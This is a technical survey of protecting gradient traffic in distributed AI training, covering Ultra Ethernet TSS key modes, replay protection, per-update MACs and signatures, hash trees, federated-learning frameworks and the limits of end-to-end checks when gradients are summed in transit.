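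In **client-server mode**, only the server holds the domain key. Each client receives one key, derived from the domain key and the client's identifier, and uses it directly, so clients can't read or forge each other's packets. The server calculates each client's key when needed. This is close to PSP, except that the master secret belongs to one domain rather than to the whole NIC.

### Keeping nonces unique across a group

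A single sender can keep its AES-GCM nonces unique by counting its packets, but in direct mode thousands of NICs use the same key and can't consult each other before every packet. TSS therefore builds its 96-bit nonce from three parts:

| Part | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifier or IPv4 address | 32 | Separates one sender from another |
| Epoch | 16 | Separates the periods before and after a restart |
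| Packet counter | 48 | Separates one sender's packets |

If NICs 5 and 6 both send their thousandth packet in epoch 3, their nonces still differ in the first part. If NIC 5 loses its counter value in a power failure, it must get a new epoch from the management service before it sends anything, because restarting from zero in the same epoch would repeat old nonces. A card that saved its counter can continue in the same epoch. The key reaches its safe limit on the number of packets long before a 48-bit counter runs out.

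AES-GCM has a fixed secret for each key, like *a* in the toy MAC, and repeated nonces would reveal it. In direct mode, the whole domain shares this secret, so if the management service mistakenly gave two cards the same identifier, a switch could use the repeated nonces to change packets from any member. In cluster mode, the same mistake would let the switch change only packets sent under that identifier. This is a good reason to prefer cluster mode, although that mode doesn't help identify a dishonest member.

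IPv6 addresses are too long to fit in the nonce, so an IPv6 packet without an assigned source identifier has the domain number there instead. That number is the same for every sender. This substitution is safe only when each sender has a different key, so the specification forbids it in direct mode.

Before the nonce enters the cipher, the NIC exclusive-ors it with a secret 96-bit mask. With four-bit numbers, a mask of 1011 would turn 0110 into 1101 and 0111 into 1100. Different nonces stay different, but an eavesdropper who reads the counter in the header doesn't know what the cipher received. Without the mask, an attacker could encrypt a predictable message under many possible keys in advance, then look for a match in the traffic of many domains at once. In direct mode the mask is stored with the domain key, and in the other modes the KDF produces it.

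### Fields that switches can still change

TSS keeps the header fields that switches need accessible by using two offsets, one marking where authentication starts and the other where encryption starts. The table shows a typical IPv4 packet when the tag covers the addresses and the NIC encrypts everything after the TSS header, as the consortium recommends.

| Part of the packet | Bytes | Does the tag cover it? | Is it encrypted? |
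|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 14 | No | No |
| Start of the IP header, with congestion marks, priority and hop limit | 12 | No | No |
| Source and destination IP addresses | 8 | Yes | No |
| UDP header | 8 | Yes, except the checksum | No |
| TSS header | 12 or 16 | Yes | No |
| Delivery header, with the sequence number | 12 or 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Operation header, with the job number and memory address | 20 to 44 | Yes | Yes |
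| Gradient values | Varies | Yes | Yes |
| Authentication tag | 16 | – | No |
| Frame check sequence | 4 | No | No |

The two addresses in the IP header come last, after all the fields that routers change, so the tag can cover a continuous range of bytes that starts at the source address and leaves those fields out. Cluster mode depends on this when it derives the key from the address, because the specification then requires the tag to cover that address.

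The congestion marks remain unprotected. A switch can slow the sender by setting false marks, let congestion build up by erasing real ones, or lower a packet's priority. The consortium puts such tampering outside its threat model because the NIC cannot tell a false mark from a real one. At worst, the job slows or stalls, but the gradients that arrive are still correct.

Packet trimming is harder to make safe. When its buffers are full, a switch can cut off a packet's payload and forward the headers instead of dropping the whole packet, which lets the receiver ask for the data again quickly. The authentication tag is at the end of the packet, so it is cut off too. AES-GCM can decrypt the beginning of a message without the end, so the receiving NIC can still decrypt what is left, but it can't authenticate it. An attacker could cut a packet short, flip bits in the encrypted header and see how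 the receiver reacts.

TSS limits the damage by restricting how the NIC can use a trimmed packet. The NIC may use it to adjust its sending rate or request the missing data, or may discard it. It may not write to memory or open a connection based on a trimmed packet. Trimmed packets also don't count as failed authentication attempts, so they can't push the NIC past the set number of failures at which it must drop all packets in the domain and alert the management service.

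The threshold limits how many forgeries an attacker can try, but it also lets an attacker who can only inject packets stop the job by sending enough false ones. A switch on the path could stop the job even without a threshold, by dropping packets. An operator has to set the threshold high enough for the job to survive some interference.

The specification requires NICs to handle services with and without TSS at the same time, so a packet without a TSS header skips the security layer and continues to the next layer flagged as unauthenticated. That layer must check that the packet's security matches the domain assigned to the destination service. Without this check, an attacker could bypass the cryptography by sending plaintext, as on a MACsec port that accepts untagged frames.

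### Old packets and new connections

TSS leaves most replay protection to the delivery layer above it, which rejects sequence numbers it has already received on a connection. This check doesn't cover the start of a connection, because Ultra Ethernet saves time by letting the first data packet open one without a handshake. A switch could record a connection's opening packets, wait for the connection to close, and send them again. If the receiver accepted any starting sequence number, it would open a new connection and write an old gradient into memory.

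Hoefler and colleagues describe two ways to choose a safe starting sequence number. In one, the sender's first packet contains no data and only asks for a number. The receiver replies with a random one and holds the connection open for it. Recorded packets are then very unlikely to have the right number, but the extra round trip delays the start of every new connection.

In the faster method, each NIC instead stores two packet numbers for the domain: the number at which its next outgoing connection will start and the lowest number it will accept on an incoming one. Both are initially zero. Suppose NIC A opens a connection to NIC B at 0, sends packets 0 to 799 and closes it. B raises its minimum to 800 and sends this number to A, which will start its next connection there. If a switch then replays packet 0, B rejects it because its number is below the minimum.

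B's minimum may also rise because of a connection with another NIC. A's next attempt could then start too low, and B would reject it and reply with a number that A can use. This delays A by one round trip, the same as with the random method. The two methods are compatible, so NICs from different vendors can connect even if each uses a different one. With encryption on, a connection must also close after about two billion packets, before its sequence numbers can wrap around and make old packets look new.

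One delivery mode has no replay protection in the transport. It is meant for operations that are harmless to repeat, such as writing the same value twice, and the receiver saves memory by not tracking duplicates. A repeated write is harmless only while the buffer still holds the same data. Training software commonly reuses its buffers, so a replayed packet could overwrite the current step's gradient with one from an earlier step. The specification suggests adding a nonce in the application, changing keys often or turning the mode off. Turning it off doesn't affect most training jobs, because only the high-performance computing profile includes the mode, not the two AI profiles.

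### What a valid tag proves

In direct mode, NIC B can't conclude that A sent a packet just because the packet has a valid tag and A's address as its source. Every member of the domain has the key used to make the tag.

Cluster mode doesn't solve this, because although A has its own packet key, any member can calculate it. In the example with address 192.168.42.1, the epoch, counter and address are sent unencrypted and the label is in the published specification. The only secret is the domain key, which NIC C also has. C can put A's address in the packet, choose a counter value that A hasn't used, derive A's key and compute the tag. B derives the same key from the header and accepts the packet. C also needs a suitable sequence number, which it can get by decrypting A's traffic if it can observe that traffic.

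The reply to this objection is that TSS keeps its keys in the trusted part of the NIC, and a correctly built card, including C's, sends packets only under its own identifier. If all the cards in the domain behave correctly, a packet with A's identifier did come from A. But the tag alone doesn't establish this, so B has to trust every card in the domain. The consortium also accepts this limit for programs on those cards, and states that processes within a domain have no security isolation from each other.

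Sharing one key across a domain matters most when the key leaks. An attacker who extracts the domain key from one NIC and also controls a switch can change gradients sent through that switch between any two members of the domain. If each pair of NICs had its own key, the same theft would expose only that one card's traffic. Giving each job its own domain at least confines the damage to one job.

The table compares the schemes for a group of N NICs that all communicate with each other.

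| Scheme | Keys that each NIC stores | Who can make a packet that B accepts as A's? |
|---|---|---|
| A key for each pair | N − 1 | A and B |
| PSP | N − 1 sending keys and a master key | A and B |
| TSS, direct mode | One domain key | Any member |
| TSS, cluster mode | One domain key | Any member |
| TSS, client-server mode | One client key, or the domain key on the server | Client A and server B |

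(Schemes that replace their keys while running need a second slot for some of them.)

In a cluster of 100,000 NICs, each card would need about 3.2 megabytes to store its pairwise keys at 32 bytes each, and the cluster would have nearly five billion different keys. Each key also needs a packet counter and other data. A group key takes 32 bytes, or 64 while the key is being changed. Hoefler and colleagues want Ultra Ethernet to support millions of endpoints, and at one million the pairwise keys alone would take 32 megabytes per card.

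These figures are for a network in which every NIC communicates with every other one, which all-reduce doesn't require. Software can arrange the processes in a ring, where each one receives from one neighbour and sends to another, so a NIC would need only two pairwise keys for that traffic. Other exchanges, such as those in models that send each piece of text to different expert subnetworks, involve many more pairs. An operator concerned mainly with the gradients could probably use pairwise keys for them and a group key for the rest, though a NIC would need to support both.

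Client-server mode identifies the sender without the storage problem, but only when traffic goes through a central machine, such as one that collects updates from all the others. That machine could tell which client sent each update. In an all-reduce among peers, every NIC would have to act as a server to the rest, so the mode doesn't suit it.

### Stateless keys for IPsec

TSS protects only Ultra Ethernet traffic, but a similar approach may become available for IPsec. The IPsec working group at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, is developing a successor to ESP called Enhanced ESP (EESP). In *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, Xia, Jiang and Yue (2026), who work at Huawei and China Mobile, propose that EESP endpoints derive packet keys instead of storing one for each connection. Their proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted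 standard.

Their general formula is

data key = KDF(master secret, label, context, length).

The master secret comes from one or more root keys that the operator has installed on all authorised devices. The context contains at least a number for the key's scope, a device or connection identifier, an epoch and, where both directions use the same root keys, the direction. The draft requires an exact encoding of these fields, because two devices that arrange them differently would derive different keys. A NIC may keep recently derived keys to save time, but must be able to work without them.

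Xia and colleagues cite PSP and TSS as models. The limits of a group key apply here too. If many devices hold the same root keys, each can derive the others' data keys, even if the context includes a device identifier. In their security section, they tell operators to consider how much traffic one stolen root key would expose.

Replay protection is also weaker than in ordinary IPsec. An ESP receiver detects replays by keeping a record of recent packets for each connection, but the proposal aims to reduce this kind of memory use. The draft has no general solution, so operators must weigh replay detection against memory use. The derivation function and packet format are also unsettled, so vendors can't yet build compatible products from the draft.

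One use proposed in the draft would give up end-to-end protection. In AI clusters made up of several trust domains, a DPU or switch at the border would decrypt traffic with one domain's key and re-encrypt it with another's. Because this device would terminate encryption in the middle of the path, it could change gradients just as an IPsec gateway can. Xia and colleagues call for strict limits and audits on these devices. An operator who wants protection between the NICs at two sites would need to put both in the same domain.

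### Versions and hardware

The latest version on the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's list is 1.0.3, from 16 July 2026. The security design has changed little since the first release in June 2025, but two updates corrected details that affect whether products work together. The consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) report that the update matched the construction of the 256-bit key to the reference software and specified which 96 bits of the KDF's output form the nonce mask. Its *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list a clarification of how NICs create the mask in direct mode. If two vendors had read these passages differently, their cards would have rejected each other's packets.

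There is little evidence of NICs that ship with TSS. Broadcom (2026) lists TSS group keys, PSP and MACsec among the security options for AI networks and shows its 800-gigabit Thor Ultra card in the same presentation, but this doesn't establish that the card supports TSS. Lockwood reports in *Ultra Ethernet* that AMD's 400-gigabit Pollara card is "Ultra Ethernet ready", but TSS is optional, so that label doesn't show that the card supports it. A buyer would need to ask for TSS by name and ask separately about cluster mode, since a NIC can comply with the specification while offering only direct mode.

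Chip designers can already buy TSS circuit designs to build into NICs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*, an article that promotes Rambus products, describes two such designs for speeds of up to 1.6 terabits per second. The article presents TSS as an addition to MACsec and IPsec, with IPsec still protecting RoCEv2 traffic and MACsec protecting the links between data centres. A cluster that trains over RoCEv2 therefore gains nothing from TSS until its operator also changes the transport protocol.

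## Authenticating each update between training processes

Authentication between network cards doesn't protect a gradient in accelerator or host memory, on the PCIe bus, or inside the cards. To protect it along most of that path too, the sending process has to tag the data before passing it to its card, and the receiving process has to check the tag after its card delivers the data.

The tag can also cover information that a network card doesn't have, such as which layer of the model a block of gradients belongs to. A tag on the numbers alone wouldn't stop an attacker from doing damage by delivering genuine gradients to the wrong place.

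The scheme is simplest when a process receives each of the other processes' updates individually and adds them itself. If processes pass on partial sums instead, each tag authenticates only the last sender's result.

### The message format

Training software usually groups the gradients of several layers into a bucket and sends each bucket once it is complete. A large bucket is sent in chunks. In the minimal format below, which is not a published standard, each chunk has its own authentication tag.

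| Field | Bytes | What an attacker could do if the tag left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Job run | 16 | Replay a message from an earlier run or from before a restart |
| Training step | 8 | Pass off an old gradient as the current one |
| Stage of the exchange | 2 | Pass off a partial sum as the finished sum |
| Bucket number | 4 | Have a gradient added to the wrong layers |
| Chunk number | 4 | Swap two parts of one bucket |
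| Sender rank | 4 | Attribute an update to another process, or return a message to its own sender |
| Receiver rank | 4 | Deliver a message to the wrong process |
| Data type | 2 | Make the receiver read the same bytes as different numbers |
| Shape, as two dimensions | 8 | Put correct values in the wrong positions |
| Payload | Up to 4 MiB | Change the values |
| Authentication tag | 16 | – |

The header and tag add 68 bytes to a chunk of 4 mebibytes (MiB), or less than 0.002 percent.

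Suppose the gradients for layers 12 and 13 have the same shape and travel in buckets 40 and 41. If the tag doesn't cover the bucket number, a switch can swap the two numbers, and the receiver will add each layer's gradient to the other layer. Both tags will still be valid, and a search for unusually large values would find nothing because the sender did compute all the values.

An error in the data type can go unnoticed just as easily. The bytes 3F80 (hexadecimal) mean 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, but 1.875 in FP16, another 16-bit format. If the shape is wrong, six values meant as two rows of three could be read as three rows of two.

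The run number needs to change whenever the job restarts. After a crash at step 5,000, a job might resume from a checkpoint saved at step 4,900 and repeat the last hundred steps. If the run number stayed the same, a message recorded at step 4,950 of the first attempt would match the second attempt at that step in every field.

The stage field distinguishes the two passes of a ring all-reduce. A chunk travels around the ring first as a growing partial sum and then as the finished sum, so the same process can send the same chunk of the same bucket to the same neighbour twice in one step. Without the stage field, a device could replay the earlier message in place of the later one, and the receiver would accept a sum that lacks some contributions.

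Two processes that share a key need to include the sender's rank in the authenticated data. Otherwise, a device could send a message back to its sender, where the tag would verify under the shared key. The receiver's rank matters most with signatures and group keys, because a message meant for one process would otherwise also verify at others.

Every header field should have a fixed length. If the sender just joined decimal numbers together, "bucket 1, chunk 23" and "bucket 12, chunk 3" would both become 123 and have the same tag.

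In an all-reduce, the receiver usually knows from its own schedule which chunk comes next and from whom. It can then build the header itself, rather than rely on one in the message, and use it to compute the tag. The sender doesn't need to transmit the header fields, and a chunk that belongs elsewhere in the schedule fails the check.

HMAC, a MAC built from an ordinary hash function, can produce the tag without a nonce, but AES-GCM needs one. A process could derive the nonce from the header fields, but it would then need a new key after every restart. Otherwise, steps repeated after the restart could reuse a nonce under the same key with different gradients.

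### Checking before adding

The sender and receiver handle each chunk in this order:

1. The sending process finishes the chunk, makes sure that nothing else will change it, and computes the tag over the header and payload.
2. The sender's network card transmits the payload and tag.
3. The receiving card writes both into a staging buffer, separate from the memory that holds the running sum.
4. The receiving process closes the buffer to further writes from the network, builds the expected header and recomputes the tag.
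5. If the tags match, the process adds the chunk to its sum, records the chunk as done and reopens the buffer.
6. If they differ, the process discards the chunk and requests it again. After repeated failures it stops the exchange and alerts the operator.

An attacker who can forge RDMA packets could wait for the check to succeed and then replace the chunk just before the addition. The process can prevent this by closing the buffer, or by copying the chunk into memory that the card can't reach and checking the copy.

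The receiver needs the record of finished chunks because a valid tag doesn't stop a device from delivering the same chunk twice within a step. If the receiver added both copies, a contribution of 5 would count as 10.

Each process should verify the tag on an update before applying the update to the model, because removing a bad update afterwards is unreliable. Floating-point addition rounds its result, so subtracting a bad value may not restore the old sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 to 1 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting it again leaves 0. The optimizer, which adjusts the model's parameters, also keeps running averages of past gradients, so one forged gradient can influence many later steps.

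A looser version of the rule adds chunks to a temporary sum as they arrive and runs the optimizer only after every tag has passed. This saves some waiting, but if one tag fails, the process has to discard the sum and the senders have to resend their updates. The process also must not forward the sum before every tag has passed, because a neighbour that receives it with a fresh tag can't detect the forged part.

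The chunk size largely determines how much buffer memory the receiver needs. An update for 10 billion parameters takes 20 gigabytes at two bytes per value. With one tag over the whole update, the receiver would have to hold all 20 gigabytes before adding any of it. With 4 MiB chunks, each incoming stream needs only 8 MiB, enough for one buffer to fill while the receiver checks the other. At 400 gigabits per second, a chunk arrives in about 84 microseconds, so the receiver has to check each chunk within that time to keep up.

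The sender needs more memory, because it must be able to resend a rejected chunk. It has to keep each chunk until the receiving process confirms it, since the receiving card sends its own acknowledgment before the process has checked anything. Between sites with a round trip of 30 milliseconds, the sender must keep at least 1.5 gigabytes for every 400-gigabit stream.

### MACs, signatures and disputes

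A MAC with a separate key for each pair of processes lets the receiver identify who sent a chunk, but not prove it to a third party. Suppose rank 7 receives a harmful update from rank 3 and saves it with its tag, and rank 3 later denies sending it. An auditor who obtains the key can confirm that the tag is valid, but not that rank 3 created it, because rank 7 has the same key and could have made up both the update and the tag.

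If rank 3 signed its update, rank 7 could save it, and anyone with rank 3's public key could verify it. Signatures also expose a process that sends different versions of an update to different receivers, because two signed messages with the same header and different contents prove that something is wrong. However, they prove only that somebody used rank 3's private key, so an intruder who has stolen the key can make rank 3 appear responsible. A signature also can't show that a process failed to send something.

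A training job can use both MACs and signatures. The processes check a MAC on each chunk as it arrives, which lets them reject a bad chunk quickly. They then check one signature over the whole update before the optimizer runs, and that signature goes into a log.

Storing every update would take far too much space, so the log would hold only the header, a 32-byte hash of the update and the signature. With 64-byte signatures, each entry takes about 150 bytes, and a job with 1,000 processes and 500,000 steps would produce about 75 gigabytes. An auditor can check a suspected update against its hash but can't recover the update from the hash. Either someone must have kept the update, or the auditor must recompute the gradient from a checkpoint and the same training examples. The recomputed gradient has to match bit for bit, which GPU software often doesn't guarantee because it may add numbers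 in a different order each time.

### One signature for many gigabytes

A hash tree (or Merkle tree) lets one signature cover the whole update while the receiver still checks each chunk separately. Take an update with four chunks, A to D, and a hash function H. The sender hashes each chunk with its header, then hashes the results in pairs:

a = H(0 ‖ header ‖ A), and likewise for b, c and d

ab = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b) and cd = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)

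root = H(1 ‖ ab ‖ cd)

An update might be split into four chunks, A to D, with hashes a to d. Hashing these in pairs gives ab and cd, and hashing those together gives the root. The sender signs the root together with the job run, the step, its rank and the number of chunks. To check C, the receiver also needs d and ab. It hashes C to get c, computes cd and then the root, and compares the result with the signed root. If a device has changed C, the two roots will differ, and the receiver can discard that chunk without waiting for the other three.

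The 0 and 1 distinguish chunks from pairs of hashes. Without them, an attacker could present the 64 bytes of c and d as a chunk. The signature has to cover the number of chunks so that nobody can shorten the update.

A 20-gigabyte update splits into 4,769 chunks of 4 MiB. Its hash tree is 13 levels high, so each chunk needs 13 accompanying hashes, or 416 bytes. The sender could instead transmit all 4,769 chunk hashes first, about 153 kilobytes, and then send the chunks without accompanying hashes.

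Timing is a bigger problem than size. A process computes gradients from the last layer back to the first, and normally sends the buckets for the last layers while still working on the others. It can't compute the root until it has all the gradients, so waiting for the root before sending would remove this overlap and slow every step. The sender can avoid the wait by signing a smaller tree for each bucket. With PyTorch's default bucket size of 25 MiB, that comes to about 760 signatures per update. Combining MACs during the step with one signature at the end also keeps the overlap.

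### Ed25519 and ML-DSA

Ed25519 is a common signature algorithm based on elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could break it. ML-DSA, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in August 2024, aims to resist such computers. It comes in three strengths:

| Algorithm | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
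| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |

An ML-DSA-65 signature would add 81 percent to a packet with 4,096 bytes of gradients, compared with 1.6 percent for Ed25519. With a hash tree for each bucket, 760 ML-DSA-65 signatures would add only 2.5 megabytes to a 20-gigabyte update. The larger signatures would have more effect on the log, increasing it from 75 gigabytes to about 1.7 terabytes.

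Ed25519 is adequate for rejecting forged updates today, since a future quantum computer can't alter a training run that has already ended. The log is more vulnerable because once somebody can forge Ed25519 signatures, old entries lose their value as evidence unless the operator can prove when each was written.

ML-DSA's security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It has been used for much less time than Ed25519, and a better method of solving those problems could weaken it. An operator who needs the log's signatures to stay secure for a long time could sign each root with both algorithms, so that a forger would have to break both.

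### Signed commitments among strangers

Volunteers who train a model together particularly need evidence because they have no common operator to settle disputes. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov et al., 2022) introduces a protocol for this case in which every participant announces a public key and signs all its messages.

Each of the n participants splits its gradient into n parts and broadcasts a hash of every part. It then sends part 1 to the first participant, part 2 to the second, and so on. Each receiver checks the parts it gets against the broadcast hashes and combines them using an averaging rule that limits the influence of outliers. Because everyone has the hashes, a participant can't later claim to have sent something else. The others should ban anyone who broadcasts two contradictory hashes.

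After each step, the participants jointly pick some of their members at random to recompute the gradients of others. They can do this because the training data is public and everyone knows which examples each participant had to use. If a checker accuses a participant, all the others repeat the calculation and compare the result with the hashes. They ban the accused if it cheated and the accuser otherwise.

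Signed messages can't prove that a participant refused to send data. For such cases, Gorbunov and colleagues let any participant have another removed, but the one requesting the removal is removed too. A dishonest minority can't gain from this rule, since it loses at least one member for each honest participant it removes.

Each participant's extra communication grows with the square of the number of participants but doesn't depend on the size of the model. With a thousand participants, each would handle about a million small values, perhaps 32 megabytes of hashes. The method withstood attacks in a training run of the language model ALBERT-large in which almost half the participants were malicious. It doesn't carry over directly to a company with private data, because outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation.

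### What current frameworks sign

In federated learning, organisations keep their data and send model updates to a central server. The server receives each update separately, so signing them would be straightforward, but two widely used frameworks authenticate the client instead.

In the open-source framework Flower, a client signs a timestamp with its private key, and the server checks the signature and the time (Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes*). By default, this confirms a client's identity but lets any client connect. In a stricter mode, which requires TLS, the server accepts only registered keys. In both modes, the signature covers the timestamp but not the update. TLS can protect the update on its way to the server, but it doesn't give an auditor proof of who sent the update.

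Flower already has much of what it would need to sign updates. Version 1.19 began splitting messages into a tree of objects identified by their SHA-256 hashes, and version 1.20 began sending large messages in chunks, according to Flower's *Changelog* (2025). The hashes help avoid sending the same data twice, but they use no key, so a device that changes an object can also replace its hash. If the client signed the hash at the top of the tree along with the run and round numbers, the signature would authenticate the whole update. The experimental HMAC feature that Flower's *Changelog* (2026) lists for version 1.29 authenticates the component that starts Flower's own programs rather than updates.

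NVFlare, NVIDIA's framework, allows proxies between client and server. A TLS certificate may therefore identify the proxy rather than the client, so the client and server also authenticate each other separately from TLS. Each signs its own name together with a random number chosen by the other (NVIDIA, *Source code for nvflare.private.fed.authenticator*, 2025). The server then gives the client a token and a signature that ties the token to the client's name. The client attaches its name, the token and the signature to every later message (NVIDIA, *Communication Security*).

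The code that checks these headers doesn't use the message's contents, so a compromised proxy that handles the message in plaintext could change the update without changing the headers, and the server would accept it. NVFlare uses mutual TLS by default, which prevents this on a direct connection. When customers supply their own connections, NVIDIA requires the communication path itself to ensure integrity. In NVFlare, the person who submits a job also signs a digest of each file in it, which protects the training code but not the updates it later produces.

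An older NVFlare component uses a signature that does not protect the message data. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.fuel.f3.cellnet.cell_cipher* (2023), the sender encrypts a message with a random key, encrypts that key for the receiver, and signs the encrypted key. The message itself is encrypted with AES in CBC mode, with no authentication tag. If an attacker flips a bit in one 16-byte block of the ciphertext, that block decrypts to nonsense, but in the next block only the corresponding bit flips. The attacker could therefore change the sign of a chosen gradient value, though this would scramble the preceding block. In the first block, the attacker could do this without scrambling any data by flipping bits in the unsigned nonce. TLS would stop outsiders from making these changes, but not a proxy that terminates the TLS connection.

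Hivemind, a PyTorch library for training over the internet, can sign the records in its shared directory, while gradients travel over encrypted connections that identify each participant by its public key. These connections end in a helper program on the same machine as the training process, but they don't let a recipient prove to others who sent a gradient. Psyche, a training network from Nous Research, distributes results with a networking library that identifies data by its BLAKE3 hash. BLAKE3 is a tree hash, so a participant can check a large result piece by piece as it arrives, and a signed announcement of the hash would cover the whole result.

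### Hashing on the GPU

The GPU has to compute the tags, because if the host's processor did, every gradient would have to pass through host memory instead of going directly from the GPU to the network card. An ordinary hash such as SHA-256 suits the GPU poorly, because each step needs the result of the previous one and most of the GPU would sit idle. With a hash tree, thousands of threads can hash different blocks at the same time.

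*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes and signs models and datasets on the GPU. Each GPU thread hashes a block of 8,192 bytes, and a second program combines the results in pairs until one digest remains. The GPU then signs a short record that contains this digest and can also include one for each layer. The data can come from storage or another GPU without passing through the CPU.

A model's layers are stored in separate parts of GPU memory, and copying them into one block before hashing doubles the memory required. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, copying took an extra 8.6 gigabytes, while hashing the layers in place took only 54 megabytes. Training software would often avoid this problem because it already gathers gradients into contiguous buckets before sending them.

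Sentry can also use a lattice hash, which adds up the block digests instead of combining them in a tree. The order of addition doesn't affect the result, so small layers don't have to wait for large ones. But if only the blocks' contents were hashed, an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing the result, so Gan and Ghodsi hash each block's position as well.

The tree is the safer choice for updates. Sentry's lattice digest is only 64 bytes long, and an update of one gigabyte has about 130,000 blocks. An attacker who changes low-order bits in many blocks has an enormous number of combinations to choose from. With the cryptographer David Wagner's 2002 search method, finding a combination with the right sum would take very roughly 2^45 hash calculations, which is feasible. This attack doesn't work against a tree of SHA-256 hashes.

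Sentry signs a finished model or dataset. Adapting it to gradients would require hashing new data at every step, on the same GPU that is doing the training. Sentry also copies the private key into GPU memory. A training process would have to do the same with its MAC or signing keys, exposing them to any code that can read that memory.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes a common method for GPUs from different vendors, aimed at models of more than 100 gigabytes. It would run the cryptography on the units that GPUs use for matrix multiplication, such as NVIDIA's Tensor Cores. Standard hash functions are poorly suited to those units because they consist mainly of bit operations and short additions, so the method may require a different kind of hash.

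### Valid tags on harmful updates

A valid tag shows who sent an update, but not whether the sender computed it correctly. The step number stops a switch from replaying an old gradient, but the sending process can still label an old gradient with the current step number and compute a new tag for it. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan et al., 2026) lists this delay attack among the ways a legitimate participant can disrupt training, along with sending constants, random numbers or values with flipped signs.

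Attestation can give some assurance about the code that produced an update. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* describes a technical preview in which hardware confirms that a client is running approved training code. It also warns that attestation will miss changes made before launch unless it covers the whole software stack, including the application.

SENTINEL checks the values themselves in training where different machines hold different layers and pass intermediate results to one another. Trusted verifier programs between the machines compare each result with a running average of earlier ones and flag values that fall outside the usual range. SENTINEL bans participants immediately for extreme deviations and after five milder ones.

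A verifier of this kind has to be a termination point because, when it detects a bad result, it may replace the real gradient with a stored average so that training can continue. The original sender's end-to-end tag would not match that average, so the verifier needs its own key, and the receivers have to trust it as they would trust a sender.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the method with up to 176 participants and models of up to 4 billion parameters. It caught the most damaging attacks most reliably and sometimes missed weaker ones.

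## Why summing gradients in transit complicates end-to-end checks

In an all-reduce, other processes or switches usually add a sender's update to several others before it reaches a receiver, so the sender's authentication tag no longer matches the sum that arrives.

### Partial sums in a ring

Suppose three processes hold gradients of 2, 5 and 1 for the same parameter. In a ring all-reduce, the first sends 2 to the second. The second adds its 5 and sends 7 to the third, which adds its 1 and gets the total, 8. The third process then sends 8 to the first, which forwards it to the second. Software splits each update into as many chunks as there are processes and starts each chunk at a different process, so every process handles other processes' contributions.

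Now suppose the second process is running altered code and sends 70 instead of 7, with a valid tag. The third process checks the tag, which correctly shows that its neighbour sent 70, then adds its own 1 and gets 71. It never received the 2 or the 5 separately, so it can't tell that anything is wrong. The first process knows that it contributed 2, but three numbers including a 2 can add up to 71. The second process could also have removed the first process's contribution by sending 5.

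Tags between neighbours therefore authenticate partial sums, not each process's contribution. In a ring of 1,000 processes, a chunk can pass through 999 of them before the last one completes the sum, and the tag it checks covers only the final hop.

The tags still prevent a switch, gateway or network card from changing a partial sum unnoticed, as long as every training process is honest and checks its neighbour's tags. The weakness matters when an attacker controls one of the processes.

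The second process could have produced the same total of 71 by claiming that its own gradient was 68, so altering the partial sum may seem to gain it little. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) calls a result a forgery if it differs from the true sum of the inputs, and a compromise if it differs significantly from the sum of the honest participants' inputs. Sending 70 in place of 2 + 5 produces a forgery, while contributing 68 produces a compromise.

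If the third process received the separate contributions 2, 68 and 1, each with its author's tag, it could detect that 68 was out of line and identify which process had produced it. It could then leave that value out or stop the job. With only the partial sum 70, it has no individual values to compare and can't identify the process responsible.

A process can also alter the finished sum as it is passed around. If the first process forwards 80 instead of 8, the second ends up with a different model from the others. This is easier to catch, because the processes can compare a hash of the final sum before they use it. The same comparison would not have caught the 71, because all three processes received it.

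### One total per site

Links between sites are usually slower than links within them, so a job spread over several sites often sums gradients in two stages. Suppose site A has the three processes above, and the processes at site B hold 4, 3 and 6. Each site first computes its own total, 8 at A and 13 at B. A lead process at each site then exchanges totals with the other site's lead process, adds the two, and sends the result, 21, to the other processes at its site. Each site sends only one total over the slower link, however many processes it has.

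If A's lead process sends 80 instead of 8, site B computes 93. A signature wouldn't help, because the lead process would sign the 80. The lead process also has to send 93 to the other processes at site A, or the two sites' models will differ. Those processes can't detect the error if they never received their own site's total.

Site A can close this gap with little overhead. Its processes can first run a complete all-reduce among themselves, so that each has the total, 8, and several can then sign a hash of it. The lead process sends these signatures along with the total, and site B rejects a total that too few processes have signed. An attacker would then have to control several processes at site A or corrupt the sum before they sign it.

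Software often divides the lead role among the processes at a site. Each process takes one part of the update and exchanges it with its counterparts at the other sites. This makes better use of the network cards, but it also lets every process alter its site's total for the part it handles.

Whether a site's total needs further checking depends on whom the receivers trust. If site B treats site A as a single participant, the total of 8 is A's update, and one tag from A's lead process to B's is a proper end-to-end check. If B wants evidence about individual processes at A, checking must start before A sums their gradients.

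### Switches that add gradients

In-network aggregation moves the addition into the switches. Each process sends its update to a switch, which returns the sum to every process. If an update is U bytes, each process sends U bytes and receives U, for a total of 2U. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (Sapio, Canini and colleagues, 2019) compares this with 4U(n − 1)/n for the most efficient all-reduce among n processes, which is 3.5U with eight processes and almost 4U with a thousand.

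Their system, SwitchML, runs on a programmable Ethernet switch that can add integers but not floating-point numbers. It works as follows:

1. Each process multiplies its gradients by an agreed scaling factor and rounds them to integers. With a factor of 100, for example, 1.56 and 4.23 become 156 and 423.
2. It sends the integers in small packets, each addressed to a numbered slot in the switch's memory.
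3. The switch adds each packet to the running sum in its slot. It also records which processes have contributed, so that a packet sent twice counts only once.
4. When the last contribution arrives, the switch sends the sum, 579, to every process.
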